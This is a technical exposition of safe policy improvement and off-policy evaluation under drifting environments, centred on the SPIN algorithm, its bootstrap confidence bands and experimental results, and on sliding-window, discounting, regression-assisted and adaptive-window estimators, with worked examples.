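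Suppose returns lie between 0 and 12, and the forecast intervals are 0.05 to 0.20 for F(4) and 0.55 to 0.75 for F(8). At most 20% of returns are 4 or less, and at least 55% are 8 or less, so the median lies between 4 and 8. The mean is lowest when low returns have as much probability as the band permits, with 0.20 on 0, 0.55 on 4 and 0.25 on 8, which gives 4.2. The mean is highest, at 9.6, when low returns have as little probability as the band permits.

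The worst 10% of returns could all be 0, so the lower bound on the CVaR is 0. In the best case, half of these returns equal 4 and half equal 8, so the upper bound is 6. All these bounds hold at the same time because they come from the same band. More thresholds would make the steps finer, but each interval would get a smaller share of the allowed failure probability and would therefore be wider. If 5% is divided equally among seven thresholds, each tail of an interval gets about 0.36%, or fewer than two values out of 500 bootstrap draws.

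The forecasts rely on a stronger condition than the smooth-performance assumption. For every threshold x, F(x) must be an exact combination of the chosen functions of time. If these functions include a constant, expected performance is then such a combination too, since the mean is the highest possible return minus the area under F. But expected performance can be such a combination even when F(x) isn't. For example, if a policy's return is always 10 − 0.01i in episode i, its average follows a straight line, but F(9) jumps from 0 to 1 at episode 100. Random variation in returns would smooth out the jump, so the condition is more plausible when returns vary a lot within an episode's environment.

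Chandak and colleagues tested the band in a simulated recommender system with five items whose rewards changed over time. A behaviour policy that picked items uniformly at random ran for 1,000 episodes, and the evaluated policy was nearly optimal for episode 1,001. The version of UnO for fixed environments gave a tighter band than the wild bootstrap when there was no drift, but with drift its band did not adequately contain the future distribution and was far off when the drift was fast. The wild bootstrap band was more accurate throughout and widened as the fluctuations grew.

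The results are average bands from 30 trials per speed, which can reveal a large bias but can't verify a 5% failure rate. The uniformly random behaviour policy also made the test easier than many real ones, because every item appeared often.

UnO can also handle a sudden shift if an upper bound on its size is known in advance. If no value of F changes by more than ε, the band widens by ε in both directions but stays between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1 in the illustration, the interval for F(8) becomes 0.45 to 0.85. The band then no longer shows that at least half of the returns are at most 8, so the upper bound on the median rises from 8 to 12, the highest possible return. The bootstrap can't provide ε because data from before a shift contain no information about its size.

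## The SPIN algorithm tested on recommendations and insulin dosing

Chandak and colleagues built the SPIN algorithm (safe policy improvement for non-stationary settings) around the wild bootstrap interval in 2020. SPIN repeatedly collects data, searches for a better policy and tests it, and it runs the baseline whenever the test fails.

### One cycle

The user supplies a baseline policy and sets the tolerated failure rate α, the number of episodes δ between decisions, and a weight λ on randomness. Each cycle has five steps:

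1. Run the current policy for δ episodes and record them, as in Prognosticator.
2. Divide the new episodes between a training set and a test set. Both sets also keep their episodes from earlier cycles.
3. Search for the candidate policy that maximises a lower bound on its average forecast performance over the next δ episodes, plus λ times its entropy. This step uses only the training set.
4. On the test set, compute a lower bound on the candidate's forecast and an upper bound on the baseline's, for the same δ episodes.
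5. If the candidate's lower bound is higher than the baseline's upper bound, run the candidate next. Otherwise run the baseline.

With δ = 4 and an even split, 25 cycles of insulin dosing give 100 days of data, 50 in each set. SPIN uses one set to search for better values of CF and CR. It then tests them by using the other set to forecast how they and the doctor's values would do on days 101 to 104.

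The search maximises the lower bound because a candidate with a high but uncertain forecast is unlikely to pass step 4. Suppose policy X has a forecast of 10 and a lower bound of 6, while policy Y has a forecast of 9 and a lower bound of 8. If the baseline's upper bound is 7, only Y is likely to pass. The entropy bonus keeps later importance weights moderate, as in Prognosticator. Step 4 doesn't use the bonus, so it can't help a bad candidate pass.

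The paper is inconsistent about whether an accepted candidate becomes the new baseline. In the text, it replaces the safe policy. The pseudocode appears to change only the policy that runs, and it compares every later candidate with the original baseline. Suppose the baseline performs at 7 and the policy now running at 9. With a fixed baseline, a new candidate that performs at 8 can pass, and a failed test returns the patient to 7. If the baseline moved up with each success, neither outcome would count as safe, but one wrong acceptance would lower the standard for all later tests. The experiments report improvement over the initial policy, which fits a fixed baseline.

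### The two intervals and their error rates

The search needs a new lower bound at every gradient step, so it uses the percentile interval, which is faster to compute. It sorts 200 pseudo-forecasts each time and takes one near the bottom as the bound. The safety test needs only two intervals per cycle, so it can use the slower interval based on t*, with 500 draws for each.

The search maximises the bound by following its gradient, which can be computed even though finding the bound involves sorting the pseudo-forecasts. This is because a very small change in the policy changes their values but not their order. If they are 6.0, 4.1 and 5.2 and the bound is the lowest, the gradient of the bound is the gradient of the pseudo-forecast that equals 4.1. The search changes the policy's settings in the direction that raises that pseudo-forecast, then sorts again.

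The test is stricter in the pseudocode than in the text. In the text, each bound has a failure probability of α/2, or 2.5% when α is 5%. In the pseudocode, the main routine passes α/2 to the interval routine, which halves it again because an interval has two ends. The test uses only one end of each interval, so each bound has a failure probability of α/4, or 1.25%, and the combined failure probability is 2.5%.

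The second halving makes the test more cautious than the user requested. If forecast errors are normally distributed, each bound lies 2.24 standard errors from its forecast instead of 1.96, so a candidate needs a lead about 14% larger. The halving also leaves only six or seven of the 500 draws beyond the bound, which makes the estimated quantile less reliable. The paper doesn't state whether its results came from the version in the pseudocode. If they did, the failure rates below should be compared with a target of 2.5% rather than 5%.

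### A simulated shop and a simulated patient

The experiments used two kinds of simulation that were also used to test Prognosticator, a recommender system with seasonal rewards and a diabetes patient whose body parameters oscillate. In the recommender system, the baseline picks each item with a probability proportional to its reward in the first episode, as an expert might design it. This leaves room for improvement even if the rewards never change. For example, with two items worth 10 and 5, the baseline earns 8.3 on average, while always picking the better item earns 10.

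In the diabetes simulator, the baseline's CF and CR are close to the best values for the patient's first day.

Both environments drift at speeds from 0 (no drift) to 3, and the safety level is 95%. The baseline algorithm, here called the stationary test, follows the 2015 procedure, so its intervals cover average performance over past episodes instead of future performance.

Chandak and colleagues reported Prognosticator's results at its best settings. For SPIN, they drew 1,000 random combinations of settings per algorithm, speed and domain, and averaged the results. They argued that the best result shows only what an algorithm can achieve, not what a user is likely to get. The number of episodes per cycle ranged from 2 to 8, and λ in the recommender system ranged from 0.00005 to 1. They also varied the size of the Fourier basis, so the fitted curve sometimes could not follow the true trend.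 They ran each combination ten times in the recommender system and once in the slower diabetes simulator.

The table gives the results for the recommender system. The violation rate is how often the algorithm ran a policy worse than the baseline, and the improvement is on a normalised scale where the baseline scores 0.

| | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN: violations | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
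| SPIN: improvement | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Stationary test: violations | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Stationary test: improvement | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Forecast, no safety test: violations | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Forecast, no safety test: improvement | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Without drift, the stationary test improves the policy more than SPIN at the same violation rate, because it estimates a single average while SPIN fits a whole curve and gets wider intervals. With drift, SPIN improves the policy more than twice as much as the stationary test and fails much less often.

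Removing the safety test raises the violation rate to about 40%. Average improvement is then lower than SPIN's at speeds 1 and 2 and only 0.01 higher at speed 3. The test blocks some good policies, but the bad ones it blocks would have lowered performance by about as much as the good ones would have raised it.

Chandak and colleagues describe SPIN's failure rate as near the 5% threshold. At speeds 2 and 3 the rate is above 5%, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the 10,000 runs behind each figure were independent, the standard error of a 6.4% rate would be about 0.24 percentage points. The rates are also averages over 1,000 combinations of settings, while a user has to pick one. An average of 6.6% could mean that all combinations fail at similar rates, or that a fifth of them fail 25% of the time and the rest 2%.

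Two features of the simulations made SPIN's task easier. The longest forecasts reached only eight episodes ahead, so the results provide little evidence of how SPIN would perform in a hospital that wants to change a prescription every three months. The environments also returned regularly to conditions like those of the first episode, for which the baseline was designed, so falling back on the baseline was often a good decision. If a patient's body changed permanently, SPIN could still satisfy the safety condition by using an outdated prescription.

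### Measuring violations in the diabetes simulator

In the plotted diabetes results, SPIN and the stationary test improved on the doctor's prescription by similar amounts under drift, but only SPIN kept its violation rate near the target. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the stationary test sometimes found better policies than SPIN but lost that advantage by also running policies worse than the baseline.

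The violation rates are less certain here than in the recommender system because nobody can calculate a policy's exact performance in the simulator. Chandak and colleagues used the decomposition

Pr(unsafe) = Pr(candidate is worse, given that it runs) × Pr(a candidate runs)

For each episode, they compared the average return of runs with an active candidate to the average return under the baseline, then multiplied the result by the share of runs that had an active candidate.

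Averaging the candidates' performance before comparing it with the baseline can hide violations. Suppose a candidate is active in 40% of the runs on day 50. A quarter of these candidates are worse than the baseline by 4, and the others are better by 2. Their average is 0.5 above the baseline, so the day counts as free of violations, although 10% of all runs have an unsafe policy. If the average were slightly below the baseline, the day would count as 40% unsafe. These errors may partly cancel over many days, but this measure is rougher than the one for the recommender system.

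### Why slow drift misled the stationary test most

In the recommender system, the violation rate of the test that ignores drift fell from 19.8% at speed 1 to 11.9% at speed 3, though one might expect it to rise as drift gets faster. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the variance of the estimates. Faster drift makes past rewards fluctuate more, which widens the intervals, so the test accepts fewer candidates and the baseline runs more often. When drift is slow, the intervals stay narrow and the test accepts policies whose advantage is about to end.

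A seasonal cycle is another reason, because fast ups and downs cancel in the average. Suppose a candidate's lead over the baseline follows a wave that starts at its peak of 3, and each episode's estimate of the lead has noise with a standard deviation of 3. The test happens after 100 episodes, when the lead has just dropped to zero and is about to turn negative.

| | Cycle of 400 episodes | Cycle nine times as fast |
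|---|---|---|
| Average lead in the record | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Lead in standard errors | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The stationary test accepts the candidate in the slow case and rejects it in the fast case, although the candidate is about to become worse than the baseline in both. The cancellation matters far more here than the wider interval.

Chandak and colleagues conclude that slow changes can be more deceptive than fast ones, and that it is a mistake to think assuming a fixed environment is harmless when change is slow. Their evidence is how often the stationary test fails, which counts a violation the same whether the policy falls short by a little or a lot. At speed 1 the test still improved on the baseline by 0.12 on average, more than at the higher speeds. The experiments included no speed between 0 and 1, so they don't show at what speed the failure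 rate peaks.

### Which parts of SPIN matter

A reviewer of the paper by Chandak and colleagues wrote that without an *ablation study*, which removes or changes one component at a time, it was hard to tell which parts of SPIN produced the results. The reviewer asked about the division of the data, the search for the highest lower bound and the wild bootstrap, and also about methods that forecast without testing for safety. Chandak and colleagues added an ablation on the recommender system. The version without a safety test, shown above, answers the last question. The other variants were:

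| Variant | Violations at speeds 0, 1, 2, 3 | Improvement at speeds 0, 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% training, 50% test | 0.0, 4.7, 6.4, 6.6% | 0.62, 0.28, 0.21, 0.18 |
| 75% training, 25% test | 0.0, 3.6, 5.1, 5.4% | 0.56, 0.22, 0.17, 0.14 |
| 25% training, 75% test | 0.0, 4.6, 6.5, 7.0% | 0.48, 0.29, 0.21, 0.19 |
| 50/50, search for the highest forecast | 0.2, 4.9, 6.3, 7.1% | 0.70, 0.28, 0.24, 0.19 |

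A small test set gives wide intervals, so fewer candidates pass, which lowers both the violations and the improvement. The differences are modest, and Chandak and colleagues conclude that the violation rate is robust to such choices.

Searching for the highest forecast instead of the highest lower bound improved performance at least as much at every speed, with almost the same violation rates. The bootstrap inside the search was therefore hardly worth the computation in this domain, and nearly all of the safety came from the test. The lower bound might matter more where some candidates' forecasts are much more uncertain than others', as may happen with continuous insulin doses, but the ablation did not cover the diabetes simulator.

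Part of the reviewer's request has not been met. The table compares different split proportions, but no variant searches and tests on the same data, so it doesn't measure how much the split itself protects. No variant replaces the wild bootstrap with a simpler interval either.

### One bound on the difference

SPIN's test requires two separate intervals not to overlap, which is stricter than necessary. The quantity that matters is the difference between the candidate's future performance and the baseline's, and one can put a bound on it directly:

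1. For each past episode, subtract the baseline's estimate from the candidate's.
2. Fit the curve to the differences and forecast the next δ episodes.
3. Accept the candidate if a lower bound on the forecast difference, with error rate α, is above zero.

If the performances of both policies are combinations of the same functions of time plus independent noise, so is their difference, and the wild bootstrap applies to it unchanged.

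Suppose the forecast errors are normal, with standard errors s₁ for the candidate and s₂ for the baseline and a correlation of r between them. The test with two bounds at 2.5% each requires a lead of 1.96(s₁ + s₂). The direct test at 5% requires

1.645 × √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂)

The square root is never larger than s₁ + s₂, so the direct test always requires a smaller lead. The table shows the required leads for an example in which both standard errors are 1.

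| Correlation r | Two bounds | One bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 0 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.7 |

The correlation can have either sign because both estimates come from the same episodes. A good day raises both estimates, which makes r positive. An episode with dose A raises the estimate for a policy that favours A and lowers it for one that favours B, which reduces r. The gain is largest when the candidate differs only slightly from the baseline, because their weights are then nearly equal and most of the noise cancels.

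*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) presents a method for safe policy improvement in a fixed environment that directly computes a lower bound on the improvement over the baseline. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. Chandak and colleagues did not try to bound the improvement directly in a drifting environment.

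If the errors were normal and the standard errors correct, the test with two bounds would wrongly accept a candidate at most 2.5% of the time, whatever the correlation, and only about 0.3% of the time if the errors were uncorrelated. SPIN's observed rate was 6.6%, so its intervals must have missed more often than they should. Likely causes include short records, skewed importance weights, and curves that could not follow the trend, which the experiments included on purpose. A direct bound would remove the margin that now absorbs some of these errors, so switching to it without better intervals could push the violation rate further above 5%.

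### Repeated tests on the same data

The failure rate applies to each update, as in a fixed environment, so the risk accumulates. With δ = 4, SPIN tests twenty updates for a patient in 80 days. If the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one is up to 64%. Each mistake lasts at least four days, until the next test can correct it.

A user who wants a 5% limit for the whole period can divide it among the tests. With twenty tests, each test would get 0.25% and each of its two bounds 0.125%. This would move the bounds from 1.96 to about 3.02 standard errors, making improvements harder to accept. Five hundred bootstrap draws would then be too few, because on average fewer than one would fall beyond each bound, compared with twelve or thirteen for about 10,000 draws.

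For an algorithm that runs indefinitely, the allowed failure rates have to shrink over time so that their sum stays finite. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) guarantees that, under its conditions, every update in a series is at least as good as the one before with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the individual failure probabilities. SPIN has no such guarantee for a whole run.

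The tests are not independent, however, because SPIN reuses its test data. With δ = 4 and an even split, each cycle adds two episodes to the test set, so 48 of the 50 episodes in the 25th test were also in the 24th. If the baseline had low returns by chance in several of those episodes, it looks worse than it is in test after test. Mistakes therefore tend to cluster, which makes the chance of having none higher than 36% but makes streaks of mistakes longer when they occur.

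Reuse also weakens the separation between search and test. Each test's outcome determines which policy collects the next training data, so later searches depend on earlier test data. This leak is probably small, since each test contributes only one bit, pass or fail.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that each test should ideally use data that no earlier test has used. But each cycle adds only two episodes, too few to show a trend and its noise, and waiting for enough data would leave the policy unchanged for months. They argue that the error from reuse can be negligible compared with the error from wrongly assuming a fixed environment. SPIN's total failure rate supports this, since it includes any error from reuse and is still well below that of the stationary test. At speed 0, SPIN had no violations despite reusing its test data. But the stationary test also reused data, and no variant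 of SPIN used fresh data for each test, so the experiments don't show how much of the excess over 5% comes from reuse.

### Work since 2020

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the SPIN experiments, a deployment in a clinic or shop, or a direct successor that tests forecasts against a baseline policy. Chandak and colleagues advise caution in quoting their results, because simulated drift may not resemble real-world drift.

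Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, calls safe learning during continual operation one of the most challenging research topics. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) reports that there is little work on it.

The newer methods mostly keep individual actions safe instead of comparing whole policies. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) cites SPIN as a foundation and introduces LILAC+, a safety layer that replaces any action that breaks a limit. Like Tomashevskiy's other context-forecasting method for driving, LILAC+ adjusts its limits, such as those on following distance or acceleration, before conditions get worse.

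Unlike SPIN, LILAC+ also keeps a safety budget for the whole run. The user sets a limit on total safety cost. In the simplest version, the algorithm subtracts the cost so far and divides the rest evenly over the remaining steps. With 10 units left and 50 steps to go, the limit is 0.2 per step, and high predicted risk lowers it further. The budget doesn't replace SPIN's test because it measures harm, not the probability of accepting a worse policy.

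In a simulated highway-merging task, LILAC+ had fewer safety violations than methods with fixed limits or no limits, while earning competitive rewards. Its safety properties depend on accurate forecasts of the context and on a safe action being available at every step.

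## Sliding windows, discounting and corrected reuse of old data

SPIN extends a fitted curve into the future, so its forecasts go wrong when performance stops following the curve. A simpler approach estimates a policy's recent performance and uses that estimate as the forecast for the next episode. This forecast lags behind a trend, but it doesn't extend a trend that has ended.

A *sliding window* averages the estimates from the last w episodes and ignores the rest:

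[ρ̂(π, k) + ρ̂(π, k − 1) + … + ρ̂(π, k − w + 1)] / w

*Exponential discounting* keeps every episode but multiplies its weight by a factor η, between 0 and 1, each time a new episode arrives:

(1 − η)/(1 − ηᵏ) × [ρ̂(π, k) + ηρ̂(π, k − 1) + η²ρ̂(π, k − 2) + …]

The fraction in front makes the weights add up to 1. This η applies across episodes, unlike γ, which discounts later rewards within an episode.

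The declining policy in the Prognosticator example has returns of 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, then 5. Averaging the first five gives 8, a window covering only the last two of those gives 6.5, and discounting all five with η = 0.5 gives 6.8.

### The best window under steady drift

A short window has little lag but a lot of noise, and a long one the reverse. Suppose performance changes by b in every episode and each estimate has independent noise with variance σ². The error of the window's forecast for episode k + 1 follows in three steps:

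1. Apart from noise, the window's average equals the performance at its midpoint, which is episode k − (w − 1)/2.
2. Episode k + 1 comes (w + 1)/2 episodes after that midpoint. The forecast is therefore off by b(w + 1)/2 on average, and its squared bias is b²(w + 1)²/4.
3. Averaging w independent estimates divides the noise variance by w, which leaves σ²/w.

The mean squared error is the sum of the two terms. The table gives an illustration with b = 0.1 and σ = 10.

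| Window w | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | 20.00 | 20.09 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 10.00 | 10.30 |
| 27 | 1.96 | 3.70 | 5.66 |
| 60 | 9.30 | 1.67 | 10.97 |
| 100 | 25.50 | 1.00 | 26.50 |

The best window is 27 episodes. In general, the best window w satisfies w²(w + 1) = 2σ²/b², so it is roughly the cube root of 2σ²/b². If the drift were eight times slower, the best window would be about four times as long. An approximate choice is good enough here, since any window from 20 to 36 episodes has an error within 10% of the minimum.

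For discounting on a long record, the bias is b/(1 − η) and the variance is σ²(1 − η)/(1 + η). The best η in the same illustration is about 0.928, which also gives a mean squared error of 5.66. Under steady drift, the two methods therefore perform about equally well when their settings suit the drift.

### When a straight line does better

A straight line fitted to n episodes has no bias under steady drift. The variance of its forecast for the next episode is σ²(4n + 2)/(n(n − 1)). With σ = 10, this is 5.67 for 72 episodes and 5.59 for 73, so the line beats the best window once the record reaches 73 episodes. The line's advantage grows the further ahead the forecast is. For a forecast 30 episodes ahead, the best window is 16 episodes, with an error of 20.3, while a line fitted to 73 episodes has an error of 14.8.

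This ranking depends on the trend continuing. The next table gives an illustrative comparison of the two methods after 100 episodes, both when performance rises by 0.1 per episode throughout and when the trend changes after episode 70.

| Last 30 episodes and the next one | Window of 27 | Line through all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep rising by 0.1 | 5.66 | 4.06 |
| Stay level | 3.70 | 6.35 |
| Fall by 0.1 | 5.66 | 13.21 |

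In the last case, the line still slopes upwards because most of the record does, and its forecast is too high by 3.0 on average. The window contains only episodes from the decline, so its forecast is too high by just 1.4. A line fitted only to recent episodes would adapt sooner but be noisier.

### Simulated changes in taste

In *When People Change their Mind*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2019) tested sliding windows and discounting on recommendations. They used two public datasets, one of artists people had listened to on LastFM and one of websites people had bookmarked on Delicious. For each recommendation, a policy chose from 25 items, only one of which the user had listened to or bookmarked. The policy earned a reward of 1 for choosing that item and 0 otherwise.

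To simulate changing tastes, they sorted users into ten groups by their social connections and created one artificial user who took on each group's preferences in turn. The user's preferences shifted gradually from one group's to the next in the smooth version, switched at once in the abrupt version, and stayed the same in the stationary version.

The behaviour policy chose its top-ranked item 80% of the time and a random item otherwise, so it chose any given lower-ranked item with probability 0.2/25 = 0.008. If a candidate policy chose such an item with probability 1, a record of that choice got an importance weight of 125. With weights this large, the estimators needed long windows. The best lengths were 10,000 recommendations for LastFM and 50,000 for Delicious.

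Jagerman and colleagues evaluated ten candidates, each trained on one group. They measured each candidate's true performance at a given moment by running it for 20,000 simulated recommendations. The table shows mean squared errors, averaged over the candidates and multiplied by 1,000.

| Estimator | LastFM: smooth, abrupt, stationary | Delicious: smooth, abrupt, stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record | 6.029, 7.787, 1.183 | 0.312, 0.469, 0.022 |
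| Window | 1.709, 3.041, 1.657 | 0.111, 0.268, 0.058 |
| Adaptive window | 1.565, 2.881, 1.407 | 0.116, 0.260, 0.045 |
| Discounting | 1.541, 2.981, 1.408 | 0.099, 0.218, 0.070 |
| Adaptive discounting | 1.546, 3.067, 1.278 | 0.104, 0.230, 0.047 |

Under smooth change on LastFM, the typical error (the square root of the table's value) was 0.078 using the whole record and 0.039 with discounting. The methods also helped after abrupt changes, although the bounds on their bias no longer applied. A window of 10,000 still includes data from before the jump until 10,000 new recommendations have been made, whereas a method that detects the jump can restart at once. In the stationary version, ignoring old data raised the mean squared error by 19% to 40% on LastFM with fixed settings and about tripled it on Delicious, where all errors were small.

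The adaptive versions adjust w or η during the run. They estimate the speed of drift as the difference between two moving averages s episodes apart, divided by s, then choose the setting that minimises the variance plus λ times the squared bias. In the earlier illustration, two neighbouring windows of 27 episodes would give an estimated slope of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1, so the estimate could easily be zero or twice the true value. In the experiments, adaptation consistently helped when the environment was stationary but gave mixed results when it changed.

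For every estimator, Jagerman and colleagues chose the settings that minimised the error against true performance. A real company can't tune w, η or λ this way. They also estimated only current performance and didn't test trend forecasts, so their study doesn't show whether these estimators or trend forecasts better predict the next episode.

### Correcting old data with new data

A window treats last month's rewards as if they came from today. *Regression-assisted* estimation uses them only to build a predictor, then corrects that predictor with current data. Liu, Chandak, Thomas and White proposed it in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*. They divide time into periods, such as weeks, and assume that rewards can change between periods but not within one. The method has three steps:

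1. From the records of earlier periods, learn a function r̂(s, a) that predicts the reward for action a in situation s.
2. In the current period's records, fit the actual rewards as m₀ + m₁r̂(s, a), giving each record its importance weight. Call the fitted value r̃(s, a).
3. Average the predicted rewards r̃ under the evaluated policy π, and add a correction from the n current records:

estimate = average over situations of Σₐ π(a|s)r̃(s, a) + (1/n) × Σ weight × (actual reward − r̃(s, a))

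Without step 2, r̃ is r̂, and the formula is a *doubly robust* estimator, a known way to combine a reward predictor with importance sampling. If r̂ is too high for some action, the first term is too high, but the correction subtracts the same amount on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the predictor is poor, though it is noisier.

In the two-dose example from the start, the candidate picks A 80% of the time and half the records have A, so each record with A has a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The rewards predicted from old data are 10 for A and 5 for B, so the candidate's predicted performance is 9. This week A earns only 8, so the candidate's true performance is 7.4. Each record with A contributes a correction of 1.6 × (8 − 10) = −3.2 and each record with B contributes 0, for an average of −1.6. The corrected estimate is 9 − 1.6 = 7.4.

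In an illustrative example with 100 current records, an estimator that uses those records to correct a reward predictor fitted to old data has a standard error of 0.16. Importance sampling on the same records without a predictor has a standard error of 0.54, because it has to estimate the whole reward, not just how much the reward has changed since the old data was collected.

The regression in step 2 reduces the noise further when rewards have shifted or scaled in a similar way for all actions. In the example, 2 + 0.6r̂ fits both new rewards exactly, so no noise remains. With many items and customers, a line can capture only part of the change. Fitting the line to the same records used for the correction also introduces a bias, but this bias shrinks as 1/n, faster than the standard error, which shrinks as 1/√n.

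For a 95% confidence interval, Liu and colleagues add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, calculated from the spread of the weighted corrections. This interval becomes accurate as the current period's sample grows, whereas SPIN's interval needs a growing number of episodes over time. *PERRY* (2025) addresses a related problem, proposing two ways to compute confidence intervals for off-policy evaluation from real data and a second source, synthetic data.

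### Experiments with videos and films

Liu and colleagues used two recommendation datasets with a behaviour policy that chose actions at random. The first was built from YouTube data, with 31,703 situations and 47 actions, and its simulated rewards followed sine waves. The second used real film ratings from MovieLens, divided into 24 periods of 60 days, the last ending in November 2019. Each action was one of 19 genres, and the reward was the user's average rating for that genre in that period.

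Unlike the corrected estimators, the windowed estimators were sensitive to how many old periods they included. Building the predictor from just one earlier period gave a much lower error than using current data alone. The regression helped most with few old periods and small samples, where the predictor was poor.

The interval results, reported in charts, show a similar difference. Regression-assisted intervals were the narrowest of those with the intended 95% coverage. Every windowed estimator that included old periods had poor coverage, and on MovieLens a single old period was enough to cause this. All 30 runs used the same evaluated policy and sequence of rewards, so they don't show how coverage varies between policies.

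Liu and colleagues also tested a simulated task with ten decisions per episode and ten episodes per period. They report that the regression-assisted lower bound was valid and tight, and they consider the method promising for safe policy improvement. They did not report upper bounds for this task. A safety test needs an upper bound for the baseline, and skewed importance weights make upper bounds less reliable. Ten episodes are also very few for an interval that relies on large samples.

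All of these intervals are for the current period. To predict the next one, Liu and colleagues fitted a curve to past estimates, as Prognosticator does. Regression-assisted estimates gave the lowest errors in most settings, except on MovieLens with small samples. Some windowed estimators that did well for the current period did badly for the next. Liu and colleagues suggest that a forecasting model can average out noise in its inputs but can't remove their bias.

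They did not compute an interval for the forecast. One could apply the wild bootstrap to the regression-assisted series, but the bootstrap's coverage theorem assumes independent errors. Each period's predictor depends on earlier data, so using the bootstrap on this series would need its own proof.

### Letting the data choose the window

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, choose a window size without knowing a limit on the drift. Their algorithm starts with the latest observation and repeatedly doubles the window until the results from the last r and the last 2r observations differ by more than a threshold based on sampling error. Its error is within a constant factor of the best window's error.

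The constant can be large. In the illustration with b = 0.1 and σ = 10, the averages over 64 and 128 episodes differ by 3.2, which is below the threshold of at least 5, so on a long record the algorithm would typically choose a window of 128 episodes or more. A window of 128 episodes gives a mean squared error of about 42 for the next episode, compared with 5.66 for the best window.

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, consider every window length. For each one, they add two quantities computed from the data and choose the window with the smallest sum:

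- **Sampling error:** a bound based on the variance of the data in the window.
- **Detectable bias:** the largest difference between the window's average and that of any shorter window, minus the sampling errors of both. A negative result counts as zero.

In tests on two real datasets, the adaptive method had to choose among prediction models. In the first, the models estimated the weekly share of deep-learning papers among machine-learning preprints over 200 weeks. In the second, they predicted apartment prices in Dubai over 192 months. The table compares the adaptive method with fixed windows, measured in weeks for the first dataset and months for the second.

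| Data | Adaptive | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints (error × 1,000) | 2.4 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Apartment prices | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

The adaptive method was not the best on either dataset, but it avoided the worst choices. The window of 64 was best on one dataset and among the worst on the other. In these tests, Han and colleagues set the data-range parameter to zero, which removes a term their guarantee needs, so the results support the practical method more than the theorem.

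*An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) estimates the probabilities of many possible outcomes. It also estimates the sampling error from the data, so the set of outcomes need not be known in advance. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) chooses between recent data and all data by testing for harmful change. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) applies this principle to financial risk and selects the largest window without a significant shift.

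*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a *Haar wavelet* transform instead of an explicit window. The transform rewrites the series as an overall average plus differences between averages of shorter and shorter blocks. The method then shrinks every difference towards zero and removes the small ones.

If the estimates are 7, 7, 11 and 13, the last one equals the overall average of 9.5, plus 2.5 to reach the average of the last two, plus 1 to reach 13. Removing only the 1 gives 12, the same as averaging over a window of two. Removing the 2.5 as well gives 9.5, the same as a window of four. Other wavelets can describe a sloping or curved trend with a few terms, whereas a window would have to be short, and therefore noisy, to follow it. The theory assumes noise of the same size in every episode, which importance sampling rarely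 produces.

### The bias term in a safety test

Without a known limit on drift, an adaptive window can give a good estimate but not a valid bound. Mazzetto and Upfal's error bound includes the unknown drift, which they say is often impossible to estimate. Han and colleagues' measure of bias can be zero when the true bias is not, because noise hides slow drift. In the running illustration, a window of 27 lags the next episode by 1.4, less than its standard error of 1.9.

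Suppose a candidate's performance is falling by 0.1 per episode, and a safety test uses the window's average minus 1.96 standard errors as a lower bound. With normal noise, this bound should be too high 2.5% of the time, but because the average lags behind the decline, it is too high about 11% of the time.

A valid bound needs an extra term for the bias. In the terms below, b is now the most that performance can change per episode, and d is the most it can change from the current period to the next.

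| Estimator | Sampling term | Bias term |
|---|---|---|
| Window of w episodes | 1.96σ/√w | b(w + 1)/2 |
| Discounting, long record | 1.96σ√((1 − η)/(1 + η)) | b/(1 − η) |
| Regression-assisted | 1.96 standard errors from current data | d |
| Adaptive window of w episodes | As for a fixed window, with a larger multiplier | b(w + 1)/2 |

The test subtracts both terms from the candidate's estimate and adds both to the baseline's. For the window of 27, the two terms are about 3.8 and 1.4, so the lower bound is about 5.2 below the average. For the regression-assisted estimate of 7.4, with a standard error of 0.16 and d = 0.5, the lower bound is about 6.6.

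An adaptive window needs a larger multiplier because the data influence which window the test uses. If the algorithm chooses among 11 window lengths (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 episodes), dividing the 2.5% error probability equally among them raises the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.84.

Like the limits in Theorem 1, b and d have to come from knowledge of the environment. The limit can be smaller if the test uses the difference between two policies. Han and colleagues compare two models by applying their window to the difference in losses, so their error depends only on how much that difference has changed. In a recession, for example, two sales policies may both lose orders while the difference between them hardly changes.

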